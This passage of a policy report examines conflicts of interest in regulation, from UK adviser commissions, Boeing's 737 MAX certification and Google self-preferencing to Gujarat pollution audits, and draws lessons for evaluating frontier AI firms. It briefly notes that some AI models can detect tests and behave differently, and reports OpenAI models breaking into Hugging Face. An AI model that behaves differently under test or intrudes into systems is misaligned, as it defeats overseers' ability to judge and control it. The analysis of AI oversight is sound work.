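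The FSA was promoting principles-based regulation when it began its Retail Distribution Review in 2006, but it eventually chose to ban the commissions that gave advisers a conflict of interest. From the end of 2012, advisers recommending investments to the public could no longer take commission from the companies whose products they recommended, and had to charge their clients directly. The reform also required advisers to be better qualified.

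Europe Economics' *Retail Distribution Review* (2014), an evaluation for the FCA, looked at what changed.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Fund sales through the share classes with the highest charges | 60% (January 2012) | 20% (May 2014) |
| Fund company's annual income after paying commission | 0.40% to 0.75% of the investment | 0.54% to 0.71% |
| Number of financial advisers | 40,500 (2011) | 31,150 (2014) |

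The ban on commission probably reduced biased advice. Sales of investment bonds, which had paid high commission, fell. Investors put more into tracker funds, which follow a market index cheaply, and into investment trusts, which had never paid commission. The evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison, and banks were leaving the advice business at the same time. But sales shifted abruptly around the date of the ban, and the banks had begun leaving well before it.

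Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commission, but advisers' own fees seem to have risen. Europe Economics couldn't tell whether clients' total costs had gone up or down.

Some firms also looked for ways around the ban. In 2013 the FCA found that a significant proportion of the product providers and advice firms it examined had agreements that could have much the same effect as commission. Such agreements could breach its specific rules on inducements and also Principle 8, the general duty on firms to manage conflicts fairly, which gave the regulator a second ground for acting against them.

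The ban did not remove advisers' incentive to recommend investing. Most began charging a percentage of the money invested, often payable only if the client went ahead with the investment. An adviser paid this way earns more by recommending an investment, even when the client would do better to pay off her mortgage.

### Who lost access to advice?

The number of advisers fell by 23%, but bank staff accounted for 58% of the departures. The banks had other reasons to leave. Barclays, for example, said that advice in its branches was becoming less commercially viable, and regulators had recently punished several banks for poor selling. Some older advisers probably retired early to avoid the new qualifications.

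Critics feared that the advisers who stayed would abandon small clients. When advisers earned commission, wealthy clients had helped to cover the cost of advising poorer ones. One survey cited by Europe Economics found that 38% of advisers had stopped serving some clients who might be unprofitable, but the average number was small, at 16 clients in the year to autumn 2013 and nine in the year to mid-2014. Among people investing without advice, only 1% said they did so because an adviser wouldn't be interested in them.

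The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that 4.1 million adults had received financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. Advice still went mainly to the well-off, and the average client had more than £150,000 under advice. Of the people with at least £10,000 to invest, 54% (about 8.4 million) had received no formal support with investment decisions. Automated services might have filled this gap cheaply, but only 1.3% of adults had used one in the past year.

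Many of those 8.4 million people may not have wanted help, since the most common reason for not seeking full advice was that people didn't think they needed it. The FCA still worried about savers who kept everything in cash. In an illustration it used for its research, £10,000 left in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, compared with £21,905 if invested. That gap may overstate the usual gain from investing, because the decade began in a financial crisis, but missing out on investment returns can clearly cost a saver more than a biased adviser's commission.

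It is unclear how much of this the ban caused, because the evaluations can't show what would have happened without it. The ban seems to have improved advice for those who get it, while disadvantaging people who would accept hidden charges but won't pay a visible fee. Banning AI firms outright from paying for their own safety tests could have a similar drawback if nobody else paid for as many tests.

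### A duty to put the client first

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's best interests. Courts in some US states impose it on brokers and courts in others don't, so researchers can compare states with and without this broad principle. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) makes this comparison using records of individual sales of deferred annuities, a retirement product that pays out later in life.

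In an earlier version of their paper, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the duty raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or about $250 a year for someone with $100,000 invested. They also found no fall in the volume of sales.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also found evidence that the duty works in two ways. It raises every adviser's costs, through insurance and paperwork, which may drive some out of the market, and it makes bad advice in particular more expensive, because a client can sue over it. The difference matters to a regulator thinking of tightening the duty, since extra paperwork burdens honest advisers too. In simulations with their model, each further tightening improved the quality of advice, though no state has tested the strictest versions.

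In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investments. Insurers usually paid brokers more for selling expensive ones. Sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to those of investors.

In April 2015, the US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, while sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion.

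The department had not issued its final rule by then. The Trump administration began to undermine the rule before it took effect in 2017, and a court struck it down in 2018. Firms seem to have changed what they sold because they expected a duty that someone would enforce. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as falling share prices, but those would not easily explain why sales of the expensive products fell so much more. The overall fall in sales is harder to interpret, because some of the people who didn't buy may have found a better product and others may have saved less.

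The state-level result suggests that a principle can improve advice without the loss of access that Britain may have suffered. One likely reason is that a fiduciary duty doesn't necessarily forbid commission, so a broker can still serve a small client who won't pay a fee. But conditions in this market are also unusually favourable to the duty, because the client knows who advised her and can sue, and a court can compare what she bought with cheaper products on sale that day. Someone harmed by an AI model might have none of these advantages.

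### Telling the client

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which students guessed the value of coins in jars. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely before suggesting a value.

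Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. Others earned more when the guess was too high. In half of the pairs with a conflict, the guesser was told about the adviser's incentive.

| | Average suggestion from adviser | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | About $16 | About $14 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Conflict, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

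Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4. The guessers discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate after the warning, but the researchers also suggested that the advisers were exaggerating more to offset the discount they expected.

Professional advisers may behave differently from students guessing about coins for small sums, because they have reputations to protect and may hope to see their clients again. Later experiments also found that disclosure works better under some conditions. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosure can put pressure on people to follow advice, and that this pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

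Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them declined when they would have to disclose it. This is a better argument for disclosure than the hope that clients will correct for bias. But disclosure helps in this way only with conflicts that people can avoid, such as an AI executive's stake in a supplier, and not with her firm's need for revenue.

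### Conflicts built into software

A brokerage app can influence a customer without an adviser. Suppose its software decides which notifications to send and learns from experience which ones increase the firm's revenue. It may learn that a late-evening alert about a volatile share leads some customers to trade more. Nobody at the firm has told it to encourage bad trades or made a recommendation in the ordinary sense.

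In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed rules for conflicts of interest at brokers and investment advisers. The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investors' behaviour or outcomes. This definition included advanced AI and much simpler tools.

A firm would first have had to examine and test each use of such technology with investors to find out whether it took the firm's own interests into account. If it did, the firm would have had to decide whether this put its interests ahead of the investor's and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. In the example of the alerts, the firm could have stopped using revenue as the software's target, or shown that the alerts no longer favoured trades that were good for the firm and bad for the customer. Telling customers about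 the conflict would not have been enough. Firms would also have needed written policies, yearly reviews and records.

The industry objected first to the breadth of the definition, which critics said could cover a spreadsheet or a retirement calculator. Firms would have to examine a tool before anyone had shown that it harmed investors, so they might have to document thousands of harmless uses. Trade groups also complained that the SEC was abandoning American investment law's usual approach, which often lets a client consent to a conflict after full disclosure. They warned that firms would withdraw useful tools to avoid the cost. The SEC's two Republican commissioners voted against the proposal.

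The objection to the definition was strong, because the SEC had tried to write one that would outlast current technology and ended up covering nearly everything. The argument for disclosure was weaker, because a customer told that an app "may consider the firm's interests" can't tell which of its alerts to distrust.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, after a new administration had changed the agency's leadership. A federal appeals court had also narrowed one of the legal powers behind it in a separate case in 2024. The proposal never came into force, so it didn't test whether a duty to neutralise conflicts in software is workable. Its failure does suggest that such a duty needs a narrower trigger. A legislator could define the conflict by the software's purpose, such as increasing sales or time spent in an app, and exclude retirement calculators.

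Opaque models would have posed a harder problem under the proposal, because a firm that couldn't understand a model well enough to identify its conflicts might not have been able to use it with investors at all. For a frontier model, whose own developers can't fully explain its answers, that could amount to a ban. An inspector can more easily check what a firm has asked a model to do than explain the model's answers. A detailed rule could forbid a firm to train its chatbot on a sponsor's payments or reward it for extra sales, and inspectors could use training records to see whether the firm had obeyed. Unintended bias would still require a broader duty and a regulator able to run its own tests.

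## How have the two designs worked against dominant firms in aviation and digital markets?

No airliner may carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA can therefore stop a product before it reaches the public, and it judges designs against detailed technical rules. Yet it leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, and in 2017 it certified a Boeing aircraft with a flaw that led to two fatal crashes.

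Digital markets are a newer test of the two designs. The European Union and Britain have both told Google not to favour its own services in search results. The EU used a fixed list of duties that applies to all the largest platforms, while Britain's regulator wrote requirements for Google alone.

### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

US law lets the FAA authorise people outside the agency to check that a design complies with FAA regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the practice is more than 50 years old and also used in other countries. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than officials do, and the FAA has too few staff to check everything itself. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

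The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, each of whom dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, under which it authorises a company and the company picks the people. Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives". They communicated with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions the experts had to answer. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, with two technical specialists for each of Boeing's airliner programmes.

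A representative has a duty to decide as the FAA would. But Boeing pays her salary and supervises her work, which gives her a conflict of interest whenever a problem could delay the aircraft. In a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. One former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems said that under the old one, he and his colleagues knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought the new system lacked that check.

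The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and to keep anything new or critical to safety. For the 737 MAX, an updated version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for new flight-control software, but later delegated those too.

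### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots lost control. On 10 March 2019, another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

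The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions when Boeing's representatives knew something important about MCAS and the FAA did not:

- In 2013, Boeing staff feared that calling MCAS a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative approved a plan to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.
- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew about the test.
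- In 2016, a representative questioned what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments.

The record of a 2013 discussion shows that Boeing staff planned to use the name MCAS inside the company and the other description outside it. Boeing later told the committee that they had simply agreed to keep the name.

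Boeing's representatives had no specific obligation to report the simulator result or the concern about repeated activation. A British financial firm would have found it harder to use the lack of a specific obligation as a defence, because it has a general duty to be open with the Financial Conduct Authority. A similar principle would have covered what Boeing's representatives knew, but they would still have needed the courage to report it against their employer's wishes.

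Boeing also redesigned MCAS in March 2016 without telling the FAA office that oversaw the company. The FAA group responsible for pilot training did not know that the redesign had made MCAS more powerful when it let Boeing remove the system from the pilots' manual. Both groups learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash.

### A compliant aircraft

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence against the regulations, since an aircraft model could apparently satisfy them and still crash twice in five months. The claim of compliance wasn't entirely right, because an alert that the certified design required did not work on most of the aircraft, and Boeing kept delivering them after discovering the problem. But that alert was not critical to safety, and the worst failures concerned judgments that the technical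 rules left to the firm. Boeing's employees had to judge how quickly a startled pilot would react, how serious a false activation of MCAS would be, and whether MCAS was new, and they did so while the company was in a hurry to sell the aircraft.

Detailed rules may also have drawn the FAA's attention to the wrong things. A 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the problems the FAA identified in delegated work were often minor, such as paperwork errors, rather than ones that could cause the loss of a critical system.

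The committee's report should be read with some caution because its Democratic majority's staff wrote it. But an international team of aviation authorities also found that the FAA had delegated so much that it could not judge MCAS independently. Citing that team, the committee thought FAA engineers would probably have caught the flaw if they had known the details, though this isn't certain.

American airlines had only one passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were approving most of their own work, so delegation seems to work reasonably well for familiar designs. It failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, when the design was new and the manufacturer had a financial reason to call it familiar.

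### The 2020 reform

The FAA had already tried a narrow conflict-of-interest rule. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit from advocating for the company. Boeing also paid $12 million, a trivial amount compared with its gross profits of more than $80 billion over the period when most of the violations occurred. The survey that found widespread pressure on representatives came ten months after the settlement took effect.

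In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*, the bill barred the FAA from delegating approval of key safety features and required it to authorise each member of an ODA unit directly. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that the FAA also had to appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with those members throughout certification.

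The Act also banned supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a unit member's certification work, with a civil penalty for breaches. Under the United States Code, interference means either giving the member other duties that conflict with her work for the FAA or "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence her improperly. According to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office, members must promptly report any interference they experience or witness.

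This wording clearly covers a manager who shouts at an engineer for delaying a test, but much less clearly covers one who gives her a smaller pay rise six months later and never mentions the test.

Congress had also ordered an expert review, which appeared in February 2024, after Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) summarises the panel's conclusion that the new structure was better but still allowed retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. Koenig (2024) reports that employees who checked Boeing's aircraft still doubted that they could raise problems safely. Frequent changes to safety procedures also confused staff.

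Fear of retaliation doesn't prove that managers retaliated, but a Senate hearing statement from Senator Cantwell's office said in April 2024 that interference was still occurring, even though the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for it. According to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024), the review panel examined Boeing before a fuselage panel came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight that January, so its criticisms of Boeing were not a reaction to that accident. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) reports that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

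The reform probably made it riskier to openly bully representatives and gave them better access to the FAA. But Congress left Boeing in control of their pay and careers, and three years later the panel still found a problem with that arrangement.

### A search engine that ranks its owner's services

Google runs its own hotel comparison service, so it can gain by showing that service above a rival's when someone searches for a hotel. Lawyers call this *self-preferencing*. A supermarket does something similar when it puts its own cereal at eye level, and few people would say it has betrayed a duty. Google's position becomes a conflict of interest in the full sense once a law requires it to rank services fairly.

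The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, first pursued Google under the general ban on abusing a dominant position. The case began in 2010 and led to a €2.42 billion fine in 2017, which Google then fought in court (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). The EU later banned self-preferencing in its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes the same duties on every company that the Commission designates as a "gatekeeper".

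Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has no such list. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first decides that a company has "strategic market status" in some activity. It can then impose requirements on that company, provided they are proportionate and promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the regime | November 2022 | January 2025 |
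| Designation of Google's search engine | September 2023 | October 2025 |
| First duties | The full list, binding from 7 March 2024 | A requirement on the use of publishers' content, imposed on 3 June 2026 |
| Date when Google must stop favouring its own services in search | 7 March 2024 | 17 December 2026 |
| Wait for that duty | 16 months | Over 23 months |

The EU was faster because it didn't have to write a new duty after designating each firm. In Britain, the CMA had hoped to impose requirements at about the same time as it designated Google, but it fell months behind, according to Mondaq's *The CMA's SMS Investigations Into Apple And Google*. The table makes Britain look slightly faster by counting from 2025, when the regime began, rather than from 2024, when Parliament passed the Act.

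The CMA took a softer approach to app stores, securing commitments from Apple and Google in February 2026 not to favour their own apps when reviewing and ranking apps. It said it would expect to impose formal requirements if the companies failed to deliver. Mondaq's *The United Kingdom Competition And Markets Authority Demurs From Imposing Conduct Requirements* reports that critics called this too lenient. In November 2026, a British proposal on links from apps to purchases outside the app store was still undecided, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google’s Mobile Platform for Five Years* (2026). The EU had already fined Google that summer for restricting such links.

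### A short duty and a long dispute

Although the DMA's duty applied to Google early, the European Commission decided in July 2026 that the company had been in breach since the first day, more than two years before. It fined Google €460 million for self-preferencing in search and €430 million for restrictions in its app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Apple and Meta had received the first DMA fines in 2025.

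The delay is partly because the duty, though fixed in advance, is closer to a principle than a detailed rule. Google must not treat its own services "more favourably" than similar services from other companies, and its conditions for ranking must be fair. Google reported in March 2024 that it had complied, and the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) records that it said the same a year later without further changes to its measures. It did so again in 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade publication that analysed the full decision.

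Much of the dispute was over definitions. Google said a box of hotel offers was just a search result in another format. The Commission treated it as a separate service because users could filter and compare offers there before starting a purchase. It applied similar reasoning to eight other services, including the solitaire game that appears when someone searches for solitaire. Google also argued that two services were "similar" only if users treated them as alternatives, while the Commission judged similarity by the tasks the services performed.

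Google complained that the Commission had shown no harm to rivals or users, but the complaint failed. The DMA requires the company to demonstrate that its measures work, so the Commission didn't have to measure the harm. Putting that burden on the company may be the law's most useful feature for a regulator that knows less than the firm it oversees.

The €460 million fine was small, at about 0.13% of the annual worldwide turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The maximum was 10%, or around €35.6 billion. The Commission was lenient partly because this was one of its first decisions under the law. A fine that small, imposed more than two years late, gives a company little reason to comply on the first day. Daily penalties are a stronger threat. They can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €49 million, so ten days at that rate would exceed the fine. But the Commission praised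 Google's progress, and The Indian Express' *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* called further penalties unlikely.

Enforcement also faced political pressure. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the US trade representative had warned the EU to stop penalising American technology companies, and that the White House was expected to announce new tariffs the next day. Kirkwood cites reports that the Commission had delayed its decision because it feared President Trump's reaction, though EU officials denied this. A fixed duty with a public start date couldn't prevent such pressure, but it made the delay easy to see. A coalition of 18 groups complained that the Commission was about a year past the law's benchmark for finishing the case.

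### A duty written for one company

The British requirement tells Google to apply "the same, objective criteria" to its own services and to equivalent ones from other companies. It also contains detailed rules, including some that an official could check by comparing dates. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers at least 30 business days' warning of any ranking change they could prepare for. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it. Because the CMA wrote the requirement in 2026, it could draw on knowledge that legislators did not have in 2022. The requirement covers the AI-written answers in Google's search results, which the EU decision left for later discussion.

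Google helped to shape the duty. It asked for an exemption to experiment with both new and improved search features, and to be able to extend that exemption beyond six months by notifying the CMA, without its approval. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that the agency exempted only new features, and that Google needs approval to extend the exemption or apply it to improvements. The CMA seems to have learned from Google without simply giving way to it, but the published version omits some confidential information, so outsiders can't follow all of the bargaining.

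Several respondents asked the CMA to define "objective" using standards that outsiders could verify, but it replied that the plain meaning was clear enough. That seems optimistic after two years of argument in Brussels over "similar" and "more favourably". The requirement excludes paid results, although some respondents warned that the boundary between paid and unpaid results was blurring. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, argued that the proposed package would do little to help competing search engines.

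There is little evidence yet of what either law has achieved for users. The British ranking duty does not bind Google until 17 December 2026. In the EU, Google has started testing changes to its shopping, hotel and flight results, which the Commission calls substantial progress. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, calls the result "product degradation" and says the company is having to remove useful features, such as instant hotel prices. The Commission and Walker could both be right. Judging whether the law has helped would require evidence on whether rivals get more visitors and whether those visitors find better or cheaper hotels.

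So far, the fixed list has led to earlier duties and the only fines, while the tailored approach has led to a duty that better fits Google's current products. Under both, someone still has to decide what fair treatment means.

### What carries over to AI

A company that can classify its own product can often decide how closely anyone examines it. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an old system, much as an AI firm might call a new model an update. The FAA intended to address this problem by handling novel work itself. Most of the safety work on frontier models is novel, so a regulator that followed this approach would have to do much of the testing itself and would need more than two specialists for each product line.

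AI firms' safety testers are in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, except that most have no formal duty to a regulator. Giving them such a duty would help only if they could speak to the regulator directly and their managers couldn't quietly punish them through pay. The duty to report would also have to be broad enough to cover dangers nobody had anticipated.

Aviation is easier to regulate than AI in two ways. Engineers largely agree on how to test an aircraft, whereas some AI models can detect a test and behave differently. A crash is also obvious, and investigators could trace both MAX crashes to the same system. If an AI model gave thousands of people subtly bad advice, or helped one person plan an attack, investigators might find nothing connecting the harm to a rushed safety assessment. Even in aviation, regulators did not ground the MAX until after the second crash.

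Platforms are also easier to watch because anyone can open Google and see which hotel service comes first, and rivals who lose customers have the knowledge and motive to complain. Neither the public nor rivals can see when an AI firm shortens a safety test. The harm from self-preferencing is also mostly financial, so a court can award compensation and Google can redesign the page. The EU could therefore tolerate arguing with Google for more than two years about the layout of search results, but an AI firm could release several generations of models in that time.

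The DMA's requirement that a company prove its own compliance would still be valuable for AI, especially if the company had to do so before a release, as a manufacturer does before the FAA certifies an aircraft. Slow decisions would then cost the company money instead of leaving the public exposed. But a company losing money every week would push hard for the regulator to let the company's own employees do more of the checking, as the FAA did when it delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing employees.

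## Who should choose and pay those who check an AI firm?

Boeing chose, paid and promoted the people who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. If it had hired an outside company instead, the checkers would not have worked for Boeing, but their employer would have wanted Boeing's business again the next year.

Frontier AI firms have two kinds of outside checker. An external evaluator tests what a model can do and how safe it is, while an auditor checks whether the firm did what a law or its own policy requires. California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and both laws let the firm choose and pay its own auditor. The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in western India.

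### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reported the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test what happened when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

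The old system already had detailed independence rules. An audit team could check at most 15 factories a year and needed a new certificate every two years. No audit firm could check the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped measurements.

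The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities. The researchers randomly put about half of them into a reformed system and randomly assigned an auditor to each, so these factories could no longer seek out a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, these back-checks also determined the auditors' pay. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

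Each part of the reform makes up for a weakness in the others. A factory could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe if nobody repeated the auditor's readings. With back-checks alone, factories would still hire the auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to be known as lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits reported readings below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than very low ones. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely in this way. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the factory hadn't hired them.

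Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

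The back-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI, because an AI auditor also has to judge whether the firm's testers looked hard enough, and a second auditor might honestly disagree. If pay for accuracy depended on agreement between auditors, it could reward them for writing what they expected their colleagues to write. AI tests are in one way easier to repeat than pollution readings, because a firm can store an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

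Another problem is that there are few AI firms, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories. If four AI auditors were randomly reassigned every year, each would return to the same firm every four years on average. Each would also know that a reputation for strictness could make the whole industry wary of it.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid agencies to rate the bundles. Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency would have lost business at once, while the penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

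Two papers that Duflo and colleagues cite tried to measure how conflicts of interest affect credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged bundles of loans more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

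The second result is more worrying for AI, because some of the agency's own staff had made the better judgment. A frontier firm could likewise publish a wrong assessment of a model even though its safety testers had judged the model correctly.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. An agency could then give a bad rating without losing its fee, but it could still lose the next contract.

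There are two traditions for keeping company auditors independent. American law is closer to a set of detailed rules and relies heavily on prohibitions. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, an auditor may not also keep a listed client's books. The international code of ethics for accountants contains some outright bans too, but it relies more on "threats and safeguards", an approach closer to a principle. An auditor has to identify anything that threatens her independence, such as a long friendship with the client's finance director, and judge how serious it is. She then applies a safeguard, such as a review by a colleague, or turns down the work.

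Under both approaches the client still pays the auditor, which may be why auditors in a survey by Nelson and colleagues were more lenient with large clients. The survey was published in the same year as the Act, so it can't show whether the new prohibitions helped. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

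### What evaluators depend on

Anyone can test a chatbot that is on sale, but an evaluator needs the firm's permission to test an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards. Firms usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A firm can therefore influence when these tests happen, what they cover and whether the results are published.

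California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want firms to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. At a state Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, described "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports.

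Evaluators can depend on a firm for access nearly as much as for money. An evaluator that accepts no fee from a firm still can't do its work if the firm denies it access. Paying evaluators from a central fund wouldn't solve this problem unless the law also guaranteed them access.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want each firm to admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. This would be useful even if some groups were timid, since a lenient report would look bad next to another group's list of serious flaws.

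Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. This would resemble Gujarat's central fund if the companies had no say in who received the money.

Testers do find some problems under the current arrangements. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers identified safety issues in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. But a firm has little reason to resent testers for finding a flaw it can fix before launch. A finding that it should not launch at all would test its relationship with them much more.

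### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn a lot from people inside the firms, who know which tests gave worrying results and which nobody ran. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may make such people more cautious about talking to evaluators.

Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never shared the company's confidential information with outsiders.

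Both sides may be sincere if they disagree about what counts as confidential. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some information, such as anything that would help someone steal its models. But it also wrote the rules, decided that the researchers had broken them and chose the penalty, and it had an interest in keeping embarrassing information private. If the messages are gone, there may be no record to settle the dispute.

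The House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the case asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November.

Their letter also described a more direct conflict between safety and revenue, citing The New York Times. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. This account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the employees who knew about the problem did speak up, and the executives put the launch schedule first.

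An outside evaluator could have taken that warning to a regulator, but only if she had heard about it. Employees therefore need a protected way to speak to evaluators, whoever pays the evaluators.

### How much can an audit establish?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would need to interview staff and see confidential material such as training processes, records of board decisions and the inner workings of models.

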